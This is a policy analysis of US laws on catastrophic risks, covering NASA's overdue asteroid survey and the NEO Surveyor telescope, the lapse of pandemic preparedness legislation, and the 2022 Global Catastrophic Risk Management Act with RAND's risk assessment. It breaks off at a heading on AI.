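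Because the remaining objects tend to be the hardest to see, projections like these are too optimistic unless better telescopes come into use, in which case they are too pessimistic. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which is funded mainly for general astronomy, should find many more objects from the ground. Finding asteroids that are very dark or approach from the direction of the Sun requires a telescope in space.

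### A telescope that kept losing

By 2006, scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had designed a suitable space telescope, the Near-Earth Object Camera (NEOCam). It would detect the heat that asteroids give off after sunlight warms them. A dark asteroid that is nearly invisible to an ordinary telescope glows in infrared light, and the amount of heat gives a better measure of its size.

NEOCam's supporters entered it repeatedly in NASA's Discovery programme, a competition for planetary science missions. It reached the final round in 2015, but in January 2017 NASA chose two missions to explore asteroids, Lucy and Psyche, and gave NEOCam only money for further study. Neither winner was designed to look for dangerous asteroids. This was a reasonable result for a science competition, because the judges wanted missions that would answer questions about how the solar system formed, while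 NEOCam's main purpose was to produce a catalogue that a law required.

In 2019 a National Academies committee advised NASA to stop making planetary defence missions compete with science missions. That September NASA announced that it would build the telescope, later renamed NEO Surveyor, outside that competition. But the project still had to compete for money within NASA's science budget. For the 2021 financial year NASA did not provide the funds the project had requested, which delayed it.

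In spring 2022 the White House proposed delaying the telescope's launch by two years and giving it about $40 million in 2023, far less than the $174.2 million NASA had projected it would need. That July Congress passed the authorization act that directed NASA to prioritize the telescope. Within a few months, however, Congress gave the project only $90 million for the year, which was more than double the White House request but about half of what the project needed.

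That November, NASA raised its estimate of the telescope's lifetime cost to $1.6 billion and planned to launch it by June 2028. In May 2021 it had expected a cost of between $896 million and $991 million and a launch in the first half of 2026. The inspector general blames unstable funding, which delays a project and so forces it to keep its teams employed for longer and renegotiate its contracts. Later renegotiations with two contractors added $136 million.

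Budget cuts may not explain the whole increase. The 2021 figure was a preliminary estimate, and GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) explains that NASA doesn't treat such early estimates as commitments. Some of the growth may have come from engineers learning more about the job. Still, the $84 million shortfall in 2023 looks like a poor saving compared with an increase of more than $600 million.

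By July 2026 the project was within the cost and schedule that NASA had set in 2022, but with little room for error. GAO found that the project had moved $35 million forward from its 2026 reserves to cover 2025, and that managers were worried about reserves for 2026 and 2027. Engineers had replaced a detector after faults in the detector system, and a new test chamber had trouble cooling components. The project had also found that it might need three observations, instead of the planned two, to track an object's orbit well enough.

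Construction is well advanced. NASA's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026), published in October, shows the sunshade on an assembly ring at BAE Systems, which is building the spacecraft. If the telescope launches by June 2028, NASA expects it to find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids of this size within five years and aims to reach 90% within ten to twelve years. The survey would then meet its 2020 goal between 2038 and 2040.

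### Why NASA put it off

NASA missed the deadline mainly because it lacked telescopes sensitive enough to detect all the asteroids, as Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration, said in ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026). But NASA had told Congress in 2007 what kinds of telescope would work and what they would cost, and it is harder to explain why nobody bought one for so long.

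The 2025 audit puts much of the blame on the telescope's place within NASA. The agency's science directorate exists mainly to explore, and scientists influence its choices through the decadal surveys, in which the National Academies rank research priorities for the next ten years. Planetary defence was not a high priority in these rankings until the survey for 2023 to 2032, so it was at a disadvantage against projects such as Mars Sample Return, a plan to bring Martian rocks to Earth. GAO reports that NASA is now closing that programme, which the White House called unaffordable.

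Few people at NASA had the job of arguing for asteroid work. The planetary defence office has one full-time civil servant, plus part-time staff equivalent to about three more. Two internal reviews in 2023 found the office too small for its responsibilities. NASA never released one because its writers expected senior officials to object. Officials discussed the other with their superiors in March 2024, but it had led to no changes by January 2025. One official agreed that the head of planetary defence should have a more senior post, but said other positions in the directorate came first.

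Fox and Van Weelden's model would predict this kind of neglect after a law passes, but it relies on effort being hidden. Here, anyone could look up the share of asteroids found, and auditors publicly reported the staffing problems in 2014. Most Americans also want NASA to watch for asteroids. Posner's account fits better because the failure was visible, but no politician expected to suffer politically for it.

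The inspector general also warns of a large drop in planetary defence funding after 2027, once NASA has paid for most of the telescope. NASA projects flat funding after that, enough to run the telescope and the existing search but not to launch another planetary defence mission. The drop would come shortly before the asteroid Apophis passes within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029, closer than many satellites. People in Europe, Africa and western Asia will be able to see it. Astronomers have ruled out an impact for at least a century. In 2025 the White House proposed cancelling the spacecraft that NASA planned to send to study Apophis.

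### Was it neglect?

A defender of Congress could argue that NASA did the most valuable part of the work first, and cheaply. In the example from Posner's book, an asteroid two kilometres across would kill 1.5 billion people. If an object more than a kilometre across hits once in a million years and kills that many, the average toll is:

1,500,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,500 deaths a year

Finding an asteroid lets astronomers work out whether it will hit the Earth. They have found about 95% of the large ones, and none of these is on course to hit in the foreseeable future. The remaining risk from large asteroids comes from the 5% not yet found, with an expected toll of about 75 deaths a year. On these rough figures, $32 million spent over eight years helped to remove most of the known danger. Few government programmes are such good value, and the next stage was always going to cost far more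 for a smaller gain.

The National Research Council's 2010 report supports the claim that the remaining risk is modest. It estimates the average toll from asteroids at 91 deaths a year worldwide. Malaria kills several hundred thousand people a year, so if a government could spend the same money on either, malaria would be the better choice.

Waiting has also been less dangerous than it sounds. If the survey reaches its goal around 2039, it will be about 19 years late. Over that period, perhaps a third of the objects will on average be missing from the catalogue when a punctual survey would have included them. Since an object of this size hits about once in 5,000 years, the chance that one of those hits during the delay is:

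19 × 1/5,000 × 1/3 ≈ 0.13%, or about 1 in 800

But a small risk can still justify spending. At the $7 million per life that Posner cites for American workers, 91 deaths a year amount to an expected loss of about $640 million a year. If completing the survey, together with a way to deflect asteroids, prevented only a third of those deaths, the benefit would be more than $200 million a year. That would match the telescope's $1.6 billion cost in about eight years, and the catalogue would remain useful for much longer. A deflection mission would cost extra, but only if astronomers found something to deflect. By the standards the US government uses for its own safety rules, the telescope looks worth building.

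Deflection is also more realistic than it was in 2005. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid orbiting a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. The European probe Hera reached Dimorphos in November 2026 and found that the impact had flattened one side. Dimorphos is only slightly larger than the smallest objects that the 2005 law covers. Parson rightly objects to spending on some catastrophes because nothing can reduce the danger, but that objection is therefore weak for asteroids that astronomers find years in advance.

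The stronger evidence of neglect is that Congress left the goal in place, provided no money for the new survey for years, and kept asking for reports. If it had carefully judged in 2007 that the survey was not worth $1 billion, it would have changed the law, perhaps by setting a later deadline or a larger minimum asteroid size. Its own staff raised that possibility with the National Research Council.

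This neglect was fairly mild, since the worst danger had already shrunk and the remaining risk is low. It was also expensive, because NASA is now paying $1.6 billion for a telescope it could probably have built earlier for less.

### What the 90% target achieved

The NASA Office of Inspector General cites the survey requirement as a model of an effective goal because it specifies a measure, a target and a date. By contrast, the auditors found little or no way to track progress on four of the eight goals in NASA's own planetary defence strategy, which included vague aims such as increasing the agency's contributions to international cooperation. Officials agreed that many of these were ambiguous.

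The number also helped get the telescope built. In 2020 the inspector general recommended that NASA ask Congress for enough money to complete the survey. NASA agreed and committed funding to NEO Surveyor in the 2023 financial year. An auditor could not easily have made that recommendation if the law had only required NASA to take asteroids seriously.

GAO's summaries of NASA projects list the source of each project's main requirement. For many science missions, including the Roman space telescope and Mars Sample Return, that source is a decadal survey, but for NEO Surveyor it is the 2005 Act. Scientists had not ranked planetary defence highly, so the law gave the telescope a claim on NASA's budget that it could not have won from them. The claim was weak enough that NASA could put off acting on it for more than a decade, but it still stood in 2019, when NASA took the telescope out of the science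 competition.

NASA might have built the telescope even without the law. It found the kilometre-sized asteroids without a statute, after a committee request and its own promise. But that promise, like the law, set a numerical target and a deadline, and NASA could keep it for $4 million a year. When the work required a new spacecraft, the agency needed a stronger reason to choose it over missions to Mars or the outer planets.

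A numerical target can also cause work outside it to be neglected. NASA can reach its 90% target without finding a single object the size of the Chelyabinsk meteor. In 2010 the National Research Council's committee recommended that NASA also monitor objects as small as 30 to 50 metres, which are far more numerous and can still destroy a city. In 2017 Congress asked only for an assessment of how NASA might search for asteroids smaller than 140 metres.

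## US pandemic preparedness laws and their lapse

Disease outbreaks, unlike asteroid impacts, happen often enough for a legislature to learn from them. Since 2001 Congress has faced a bioterrorist attack, an avian influenza scare, an influenza pandemic, outbreaks of Ebola and Zika, and Covid-19. It responded with several preparedness laws and large emergency budgets. But much of the main law expired in September 2023, and Congress had not renewed it by early December 2026.

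### The anthrax letters and a guaranteed buyer

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. The following year Congress passed a bioterrorism law that authorized grants to states and let the government stock medicines and equipment for an attack or other health emergency. *Reauthorizing PAHPA* (Keyes and Zinberg 2023), a brief for the conservative Paragon Health Institute, traces both measures to earlier laws, the national stockpile to a spending law for 1999 and the state grants to a law of 2000. This fits the prediction that specialists have their proposals ready before the event that gets them passed.

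Some of the medicines the government wanted to stock did not exist. A company that developed a better anthrax vaccine would have only one important customer, the government, which might lose interest before the vaccine was ready. The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 let the government sign a contract to buy a medical countermeasure, such as a vaccine, drug or test, up to eight years before the product was likely to qualify for approval.

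In the Homeland Security spending law for 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion for BioShield purchases over ten years. It used an advance appropriation because a yearly budget would not have reassured a company that expected to deliver its product in 2010.

The largest early BioShield contract failed. In November 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed to pay about $880 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small Californian company. HHS would pay only on delivery, so VaxGen had to fund years of testing on its own. The company fell behind schedule, and HHS cancelled the contract in December 2006 without receiving a dose.

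### The 2006 Act

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) became law that month. The Congressional Research Service attributes it partly to the reorganisation of emergency management after the 2001 attacks and the 2005 hurricanes. The other cause was the avian influenza scare of 2005, which prompted reviews that found state and local health departments unprepared to detect a deadly outbreak quickly.

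The 2001 attacks had also exposed poor coordination of federal medical teams. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), published by ASPR, the federal agency that now runs these teams, reports that some had no clear direction in the first hours and waited at staging areas that did not match the need.

The Act put HHS in charge of the medical side of federal emergency response and created the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, whose office is now the agency ASPR. It continued two yearly grant programmes, one for state and local health departments and one for hospitals. It also required HHS to publish a national health security strategy every four years and build a network to combine health data from the states.

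The Act's most important creation was the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies pay for the late stages of developing a countermeasure, where VaxGen had run into trouble. The Act itself provided no money, so BARDA and the grants depended on yearly appropriations, transfers from BioShield and emergency bills.

The law covers emergencies of any origin, "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural", so staff who are waiting for a pandemic can work on more common disasters. ASPR's *A Promise Kept on Saipan* (2026) describes the response to a typhoon that flooded one of the island's two dialysis centres in 2026. Patients with kidney failure are in danger after about five days without treatment. Federal coordinators helped move them to the other centre and, when its power failed, helped get it one of the few generators on the island. No patient died.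 This is the agency's own account, but it shows how a programme can stay in practice between pandemics, which an asteroid survey has no comparable way of doing.

### Renewals in 2013 and 2019

Congress renewed the Act in March 2013 and June 2019, and outbreaks influenced what it added each time. The 2013 law followed the 2009–10 influenza pandemic, which mainly affected children, and included new provisions for treating children in emergencies. It also allowed states to reassign some staff temporarily during a health emergency. The 2019 law followed Ebola and Zika, and brought several infectious disease programmes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) into the Act.

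The timing of the renewals had more to do with expiry dates than with outbreaks. The original Act's spending authorizations expired in 2011, and Congress renewed them about 17 months late. The 2013 law's authorizations expired in 2018, and the next renewal came nine months late. The influenza pandemic had been over for two and a half years when the first renewal passed. The prediction that laws follow events within about two years therefore fits the 2006 Act better than its renewals.

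Neither renewal was controversial. Keyes and Zinberg report that the House passed the 2013 law by 370 votes to 28 and the Senate by unanimous consent, and that both chambers passed the 2019 law by voice vote, six months before Covid-19 appeared.

### What the laws delivered against Covid-19

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best prepared of 195 countries for an epidemic. More than 1.1 million Americans then died of Covid-19. The preparedness laws did help with one part of the response, vaccine development.

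Keyes and Zinberg, who criticise much of the federal response, credit BARDA and its partnerships with companies for Operation Warp Speed, the programme that brought new vaccines into use in about ten months. BARDA had already worked with some of the companies. In 2016 it agreed to pay Moderna up to $125 million to develop a Zika vaccine using mRNA, the technology Moderna later used in its Covid-19 vaccine. In April 2020 BARDA agreed to pay up to $483 million towards that vaccine.

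Pfizer, a far larger company, paid for its own development and accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable on delivery. This was essentially the BioShield model, which had failed with VaxGen but worked with a company that could afford to wait for its money. The government needed both purchase contracts like this one and contracts that funded development, and by 2020 it had officials with years of experience writing them. Most of the money came from emergency bills.

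Some of BARDA's preparations failed. In 2012 it contracted with Emergent BioSolutions to keep a Baltimore factory ready to make pandemic vaccines. In early 2021 contamination there ruined about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

The stockpile was a clearer failure. It handed out about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect health workers, during the 2009–10 pandemic, and the government never replaced most of them. In March 2020 it held about 12 million N95s and 30 million surgical masks. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion masks in a year, so the stockpile had roughly 1% of what the country might need.

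Keyes and Zinberg reply that the stockpile was built mainly for anthrax or smallpox attacks, and that nobody meant it to supply every state through a long pandemic. They think it should cover the first weeks while private manufacturers increase production. This division of labour is reasonable, but 1% of a year's supply lasts less than four days, and manufacturers needed months.

Testing failed for different reasons. The CDC sent laboratories a faulty test in early February 2020, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not relax its rules on laboratories' own tests until the end of the month. Neither problem was a shortage of money. Keyes and Zinberg blame the CDC for the delay, though the rules were the FDA's.

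The 2006 Act also ordered HHS to build a data network that would show the spread of disease across the country in nearly real time. GAO criticised the department's lack of progress in 2010 and 2017, and reported in 2022 that it still had not built the network. In January 2022 GAO added the department's leadership of health emergencies to its list of high-risk government activities, citing more than a decade of persistent problems. As with asteroids, repeated audits did not fix the failure, but the asteroid law had set a percentage target that let anyone check progress.

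Keyes and Zinberg blame these failures on poor execution and reject the "false narrative" that a lack of federal money caused them. They argue that the CDC had taken on too many tasks unrelated to infectious disease, and note that some hospitals struggled despite years of preparedness grants. Their explanation fits testing well but the stockpile less well, because replacing the masks would have left less money for anthrax and smallpox products unless the budget grew.

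### Three ways of paying

Congress has paid for pandemic preparedness through an advance appropriation, yearly appropriations and emergency bills. The table gives approximate amounts. The grant figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Keyes and Zinberg.

| Source of money | Amounts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BioShield, advance appropriation | $5.6 billion for 2004–2013 | Congress moved or cancelled about $2.3 billion |
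| BioShield, yearly appropriations | $255 million in 2014; $510 million in 2016; $710 million in 2018; $820 million in 2023 | Fell sharply, then recovered |
| Grants to health departments | $918 million in 2002; $561 million in 2022 | Shrank by 39%, or over 60% after inflation |
| Grants for hospitals | $500 million in 2003; $240 million in 2023 | Shrank by about half, or 70% after inflation |
| Emergency bills | $6.1 billion for avian influenza (2005–06); $7.7 billion for pandemic influenza (2009); $5.4 billion for Ebola (2014); $1.1 billion for Zika (2016) | Large, but temporary |

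The advance appropriation did not bind later Congresses, which redirected about 40% of it. But most of that money went to BARDA to develop countermeasures, so Congress was partly correcting the design flaw that the VaxGen contract had exposed. Smaller sums went to basic research and pandemic influenza.

Even after these transfers, BioShield kept about $3.3 billion over its first ten years, or $330 million a year. It then had to compete for funding in the yearly budget, and its first appropriation was only $255 million. Congress provided about $2.2 billion of the $2.8 billion that the 2013 renewal had authorized for the next five years. The advance money was safer because Congress had to act to take it away, while yearly funding stops unless Congress approves it again.

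The grants for health departments and hospitals eroded most. Fox and Van Weelden's model would suggest this, because the grants pay for staff, training and laboratories, whose benefits are hard to see between emergencies. *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (Murphy 2026), written for the association of state health officials, reports former CDC director Julie Gerberding's complaint that "boom and bust" funding harms readiness. In its 2026 budget, the Trump administration proposed to eliminate some of ASPR's programmes and move others. It has also ordered that responsibility for preparedness shift towards the states, which could leave them doing more with these smaller grants.

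The two grants still came to about $800 million a year, nearly twenty times NASA's budget for finding asteroids. This supports the prediction that dangers with smaller, recurring versions attract more money. But the gap doesn't prove that Congress neglects asteroids, because pandemics also kill far more people.

Emergency bills provided much larger sums, and the 2009 bill alone provided more than both grants together would in nine years at their recent levels. Reiling (2026), writing for a coalition that promotes global health research, explains that BARDA's work on emerging diseases has depended mainly on such bills, and cites an estimate that a proper programme would need $775 million.

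Waiting for an emergency before spending is partly sensible, because nobody could have designed a Covid-19 vaccine before the virus appeared and, as Keyes and Zinberg rightly point out, the government cannot prepare for every hypothetical disease. But emergency money comes too late to train laboratory staff or build a data network, and Congress can be slow to provide it. The White House asked for $1.9 billion to fight Zika in February 2016, and Congress provided $1.1 billion that September. While Congress delayed, the administration took about $590 million from other accounts, mainly money for Ebola, and the CDC diverted $44 million from grants that help states prepare for emergencies.

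The avian influenza bills were an exception, since Congress passed them before any pandemic had begun. A frightening near miss can evidently lead legislators to spend heavily on prevention, but Congress did not make this increase in funding permanent.

### The White House office

Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022, as part of a large spending law. Covid-19 had exposed problems with coordination, supply chains and data, and agencies had used emergency money to set up new programmes, such as one at the CDC for forecasting outbreaks. The Act gave some of these programmes a permanent basis in law. It also required a new Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House to coordinate all the agencies.

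The Biden administration opened the office on 21 July 2023, and its first director, the retired general Paul Friedrichs, started on 7 August, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023). The office coordinated the response to mpox and avian influenza, surveyed federal spending on countermeasures and wrote a playbook for outbreaks. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* says its staff peaked at 15 in 2024, while Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*, by a former leader of the office, says it had more than 20 experts.

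The Trump administration inherited six of the office's staff in January 2025, and all had left by the end of June. Gerald Parker, the White House's senior biosecurity official, resigned in July. NOTUS reports that he had been appointed to lead the office, but Think Global Health says his only post was at the National Security Council. Either way, the office had no staff for about a year, although the law requiring it remained in force.

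In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the White House borrowed Sara Brenner from HHS to lead the office, where she was the only official. That month the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) requested government records to find out which plans now guide the federal response to an outbreak. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Brenner acting head of the FDA (ABC News, *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner*, 2026), so unless somebody replaces her at the office, its only official will also be running the FDA.

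The White House says that three of its policy councils are handling pandemic preparedness together. There was also a reasonable case against the office. In 2023 Keyes and Zinberg warned that most of its functions duplicated ASPR's and could confuse lines of authority. If they were right, the proper remedy was for Congress to amend the law. There is some evidence that coordination suffered. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules within months for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, but a year later officials had not finished them. A former official blamed the delay on staff turnover.

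The office depended on the president's willingness to staff it, which made it hard to maintain even though it cost little and no industry had reason to oppose it. The law requiring the office turned out to be weaker than a contract with a company, which can sue if the government doesn't pay.

### What expired in 2023

Only parts of the 2006 Act have expired, mostly spending authorizations, although people on both sides of the debate describe the whole Act as expired. The current status of each part is as follows.

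| Part of the law | Position since September 2023 |
|---|---|
| ASPR, BARDA, the stockpile, HHS's leading role in health emergencies | Still in law |
| Spending authorizations, including those for the two grants | Expired, but Congress kept funding the grants |
| Seven provisions with sunset dates | Extended for months at a time |
| BARDA's venture-capital-style investment partnership | In force until the end of the 2028 financial year |

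Because Congress kept appropriating the money, the CDC could still award grants, but the grants' rules and suggested funding levels are out of date. Expired authorizations are common across government, and Senate appropriators have responded mainly with reporting requirements. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for 2027 tells agencies to list the last year each of their programmes was authorized.

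The provisions with sunset dates matter more. Axios lists them as ASPR's power to hire disaster medical staff directly, the power of states and tribes to reassign federally funded staff, three advisory committees, and some of BARDA's powers to work with companies. If the reassignment power lapses, a state can't use it to move a federally paid HIV worker to an Ebola outbreak.

Stopgap laws extended these provisions to 8 March 2024, then to the end of that year, and later to 30 September 2025. The government shut down the next day. The lapse in funding lasted 42 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026*, and the seven provisions had no extension during that time.

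The law that ended the shutdown again extended some preparedness programmes, according to the Arizona Public Health Association's *What the New Funding Deal Means for Public Health* (2025). The law's stopgap funding ran to 30 January 2026. In March 2026, Reiling still described many of the Act's powers as dependent on temporary extensions.

The lapse therefore seems to have done only modest direct damage. The larger harm is that Congress has not revised the main law since before Covid-19, apart from changes in 2022. Companies and states also cannot easily plan around a power that may expire in three months.

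### Why renewal stalled

In July 2023 a House committee approved two bills to renew the Act, both on party-line votes. The bills mostly continued existing programmes for four years. Democrats wanted them to give the FDA new powers to deal with drug shortages, but Republicans were reluctant to expand the agency's authority and considered the subject outside the law's scope. The Senate's bill was much broader, covering drug shortages, compensation for vaccine injuries, laboratory safety, wastewater testing for disease and a national board on health data.

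Some conservatives opposed even a simple renewal. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, objected to the way the government had promoted Covid-19 vaccines. Members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, joined Roy in demanding lower spending, a commission on vaccine liability and the release of Covid-19 data before any vote. Keyes and Zinberg, who were more moderate, supported a narrow renewal and suggested that Congress consider barring the federal government from using the grants to promote mandates and lockdowns. They also suggested that Congress give itself more chance to review emergency declarations.

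The bill's size also made it harder to pass. Leaders needed a larger bill to attach it to, and Congress was preoccupied with keeping the government open. In December 2024, negotiators put a compromise into a government funding package. Murphy reports that Congress removed it, along with many other provisions, after members of Trump's transition team objected to the package's size.

This history does not fit the theory of focusing events well. Covid-19 was the deadliest pandemic in the United States for a century, and advocates had proposals ready, yet the law was easier to renew before the pandemic than after it. The pandemic did open a policy window, in which Congress passed the 2022 Act, but it also turned vaccines, lockdowns and the CDC into partisan subjects. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues' argument that people's views of risk reflect their cultural values explains the opposition to renewal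 better than fading memory does, since the opponents remembered the pandemic well.

In early 2026 Neal Dunn, a Republican congressman from Florida, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, restarted the effort by asking interested groups for comments. The American Hospital Association (2026) was among those that replied. Reiling's coalition asked for dedicated funding for emerging diseases and explicit permission for BARDA to invest in mRNA technology. It made the second request because HHS had announced in August 2025 that it was ending 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million.

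Dunn and Trahan introduced their bill on 24 November 2026 under a new name, the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) presents it as a way to put programmes for hospitals and local health departments "back on solid footing". Dunn cited new Ebola strains and Iran's nuclear ambitions.

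The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. The sponsors have about four weeks left, and Congress must also settle government funding in that time. CIDRAP's *White House pulls Heidi Overton's nomination for FDA chief* notes that Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so a new version of the bill would probably reopen the argument about drug shortages.

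## The US law on all global catastrophic risks

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers many kinds of disaster, unlike the asteroid and pandemic laws, which each cover one. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) interpreted "emerging technologies" in the Act to include AI, which makes the Act the only US statute that covers AI along with asteroids and pandemics.

A good argument for a law like this is that people need food, water and shelter after almost any catastrophe, so a single plan can cover several dangers that are each too unlikely to get their own.

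### How the Act passed

Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio, and Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the bill in June 2022. Peters chaired the Senate homeland security committee and Portman was its senior Republican, which gave the bill an early advantage. The committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 3 August.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs explained its reasons for the bill in *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). It cited the Global Challenges Foundation and the National Intelligence Council on the range of possible catastrophes, and named AI once, as a technology that people might abuse. The sponsors gave AI more prominence in the committee's press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, where they presented the bill partly as a way to counter AI's risks.

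Nobody told the senators what the work would cost. The Congressional Budget Office sent its figures in November, three months after the committee voted. It expected no effect on spending outside the yearly appropriations and almost none on revenue, but it listed spending from the yearly appropriations as "Not estimated".

The bill never passed on its own. LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists it as having died on the Senate calendar, where it was placed on 13 December. Ten days later, a revised version became law as part of the annual defence act, a huge bill that members had many other reasons to support.

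This history fits the prediction that planning duties pass easily, since the measure looked cheap, regulated no company and mostly ordered documents. It is weaker evidence that laws follow events. Covid-19 was still killing Americans in 2022 and may well have helped the bill pass, but the committee did not mention it when making the case for the bill. Because the bill passed easily, few members had put any effort into it and few had a reason to check on it later, and Portman retired from the Senate eleven days after it took effect.

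### What Congress took out

The table compares the U.S. Senate's original bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, with the version the committee approved and the final law.

| | Original bill | Committee's version | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The President, with a new interagency committee | The President, with a new interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
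| Assessment of the risks | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years | Within a year, then every ten years |
| Report on continuity of government | Within 180 days of the assessment | Within 180 days of the assessment | None |
| Strategy for civilians' basic needs | Within a year | No deadline | No deadline |

The continuity report would have examined whether the government could keep its essential functions going after a global catastrophe. The original bill required the report to include a budget proposal, which would have given Congress a cost estimate for at least one kind of preparation.

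The change of responsibility probably mattered more. Under section 825 of the U.S. Code, the Act gives the Secretary no new authority "except to coordinate and facilitate the development of the assessments and reports". The Secretary must work with more than a dozen other departments and agencies, including Defense and Energy, but the Act provides no power to compel them. Congress also left the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the Federal Reserve off the list of officials to involve, although both were on the committee's list.

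A White House committee might have had more influence over the departments, but it could have lost all its staff, as the White House pandemic office did.

### Duties that wait for one another

The first assessment was due on 23 December 2023. The Act also requires DHS to add an annex containing the strategy for looking after civilians to each of the government's interagency emergency plans. FEMA must lead a national exercise to test the strategy within a year of that addition, and DHS must report to Congress on how the exercise went within a year of holding it.

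The annex must be based on a scenario in which several kinds of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments are largely out of action, and the armed forces are too busy fighting, or too badly affected, to help much. It must cover public alerts, supplies of basic goods and relief agreements with allies.

The annex has no deadline, and the exercise and the final report fall due only after FEMA adds it, so officials can leave most of the Act undone without missing a deadline. If Congress had kept the original one-year limit, the strategy would have been due in December 2023, the exercise by December 2024 and the final report by December 2025. DHS must also give Congress recommendations on gaps in preparedness and on any extra powers that agencies need. These have no deadline either, and they would be hard to write without a strategy because they concern how to carry it out.

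In March 2025 FEMA listed seven annexes to its main response plan, covering food and agriculture, power cuts, oil and chemical incidents, nuclear incidents, biological incidents, evacuation and space weather. The annex ordered in 2022 was not on the list. It may still exist, because the list may have been incomplete and FEMA keeps some plans off public systems for security reasons. The committee's version of the bill would have made the strategy public, but the final law does not require this.

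The existing annexes could help in several of the catastrophes that the Act covers. But a plan for one type of incident is a poor substitute for a plan that assumes the states and the army cannot help. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* reports that the Trump administration and some members of Congress have been reviewing FEMA. The agency may therefore have other priorities.

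The Act has no expiry date and remains in force. It authorizes no money, so DHS has to pay for the work from its other funds. DHS did this for the assessment, which it commissioned from a research centre that RAND runs for the department.

### What RAND found

RAND announced the assessment in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) on 31 October 2024, ten months after the statutory deadline. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed unclassified research on six dangers. For each one, they considered how it could cause a catastrophe, what could reduce the risk, how good the evidence was and whether the risk would change over the next decade.

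They judged consequences in four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of "human capability", which includes people's health and their control over their surroundings. Counting deaths alone would miss a disaster that killed relatively few people but left most countries without a working government. The table gives their main findings.

| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
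|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 30 metres across: every 100 years; 300 metres: every 100,000 years; 3 km: every 10 million years | Good, from geology and telescopes | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | About 1 in 15,000 a year | Clear that they happen, but the geological record has gaps | Steady |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, poor for tipping points | Rising |
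| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, poor for engineered ones | Rising |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Very little | Rising, with low confidence |

On these figures, a supervolcano is about 670 times as likely to erupt in a given year as a three-kilometre asteroid is to hit. Such an eruption would be at least 100 times as large as Mount Pinatubo's in 1991 and could cool the climate for years. NASA has searched for asteroids for decades, but there is no organised international effort to watch for supervolcanic eruptions.

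There is a good reason for part of this difference, even though it looks like neglect. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent an eruption, so Parson's objection to spending on unpreventable dangers is stronger for eruptions than for asteroids. Monitoring is still justified, since an eruption may give weeks or years of warning, which would allow time to move people and store food.

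The dangers can also make one another worse. A severe pandemic could raise the risk of war, and a war could destroy the international cooperation needed to deflect an asteroid. Measures such as food reserves would help in most of these disasters. Both points strengthen the case for a law that covers them all.

### Is climate change on the list?

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., in *Global Existential Risks* (2024), called the assessment "an excellent starting point" and pointed out that it does not identify climate change as an existential risk. He stressed a passage in which Willis and colleagues said they knew of no published study suggesting that climate change could kill a quarter of the population, about two billion people worldwide, which is one definition of a catastrophic health risk.

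Pielke is right about extinction, but the Act also covers lesser catastrophes. Willis and colleagues also use a second definition, with a threshold of ten million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. It requires only one two-hundredth as many deaths as the first, and climate change could meet it much more easily. They also think warming above 4°C could be catastrophic, though unlikely.

Pielke worries more about dangers that nobody is watching, and cites Covid-19 as a disaster that followed a long period of little attention. This is a weak example for the United States, because Congress had renewed its pandemic law only months before the outbreak.

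### What it says about AI

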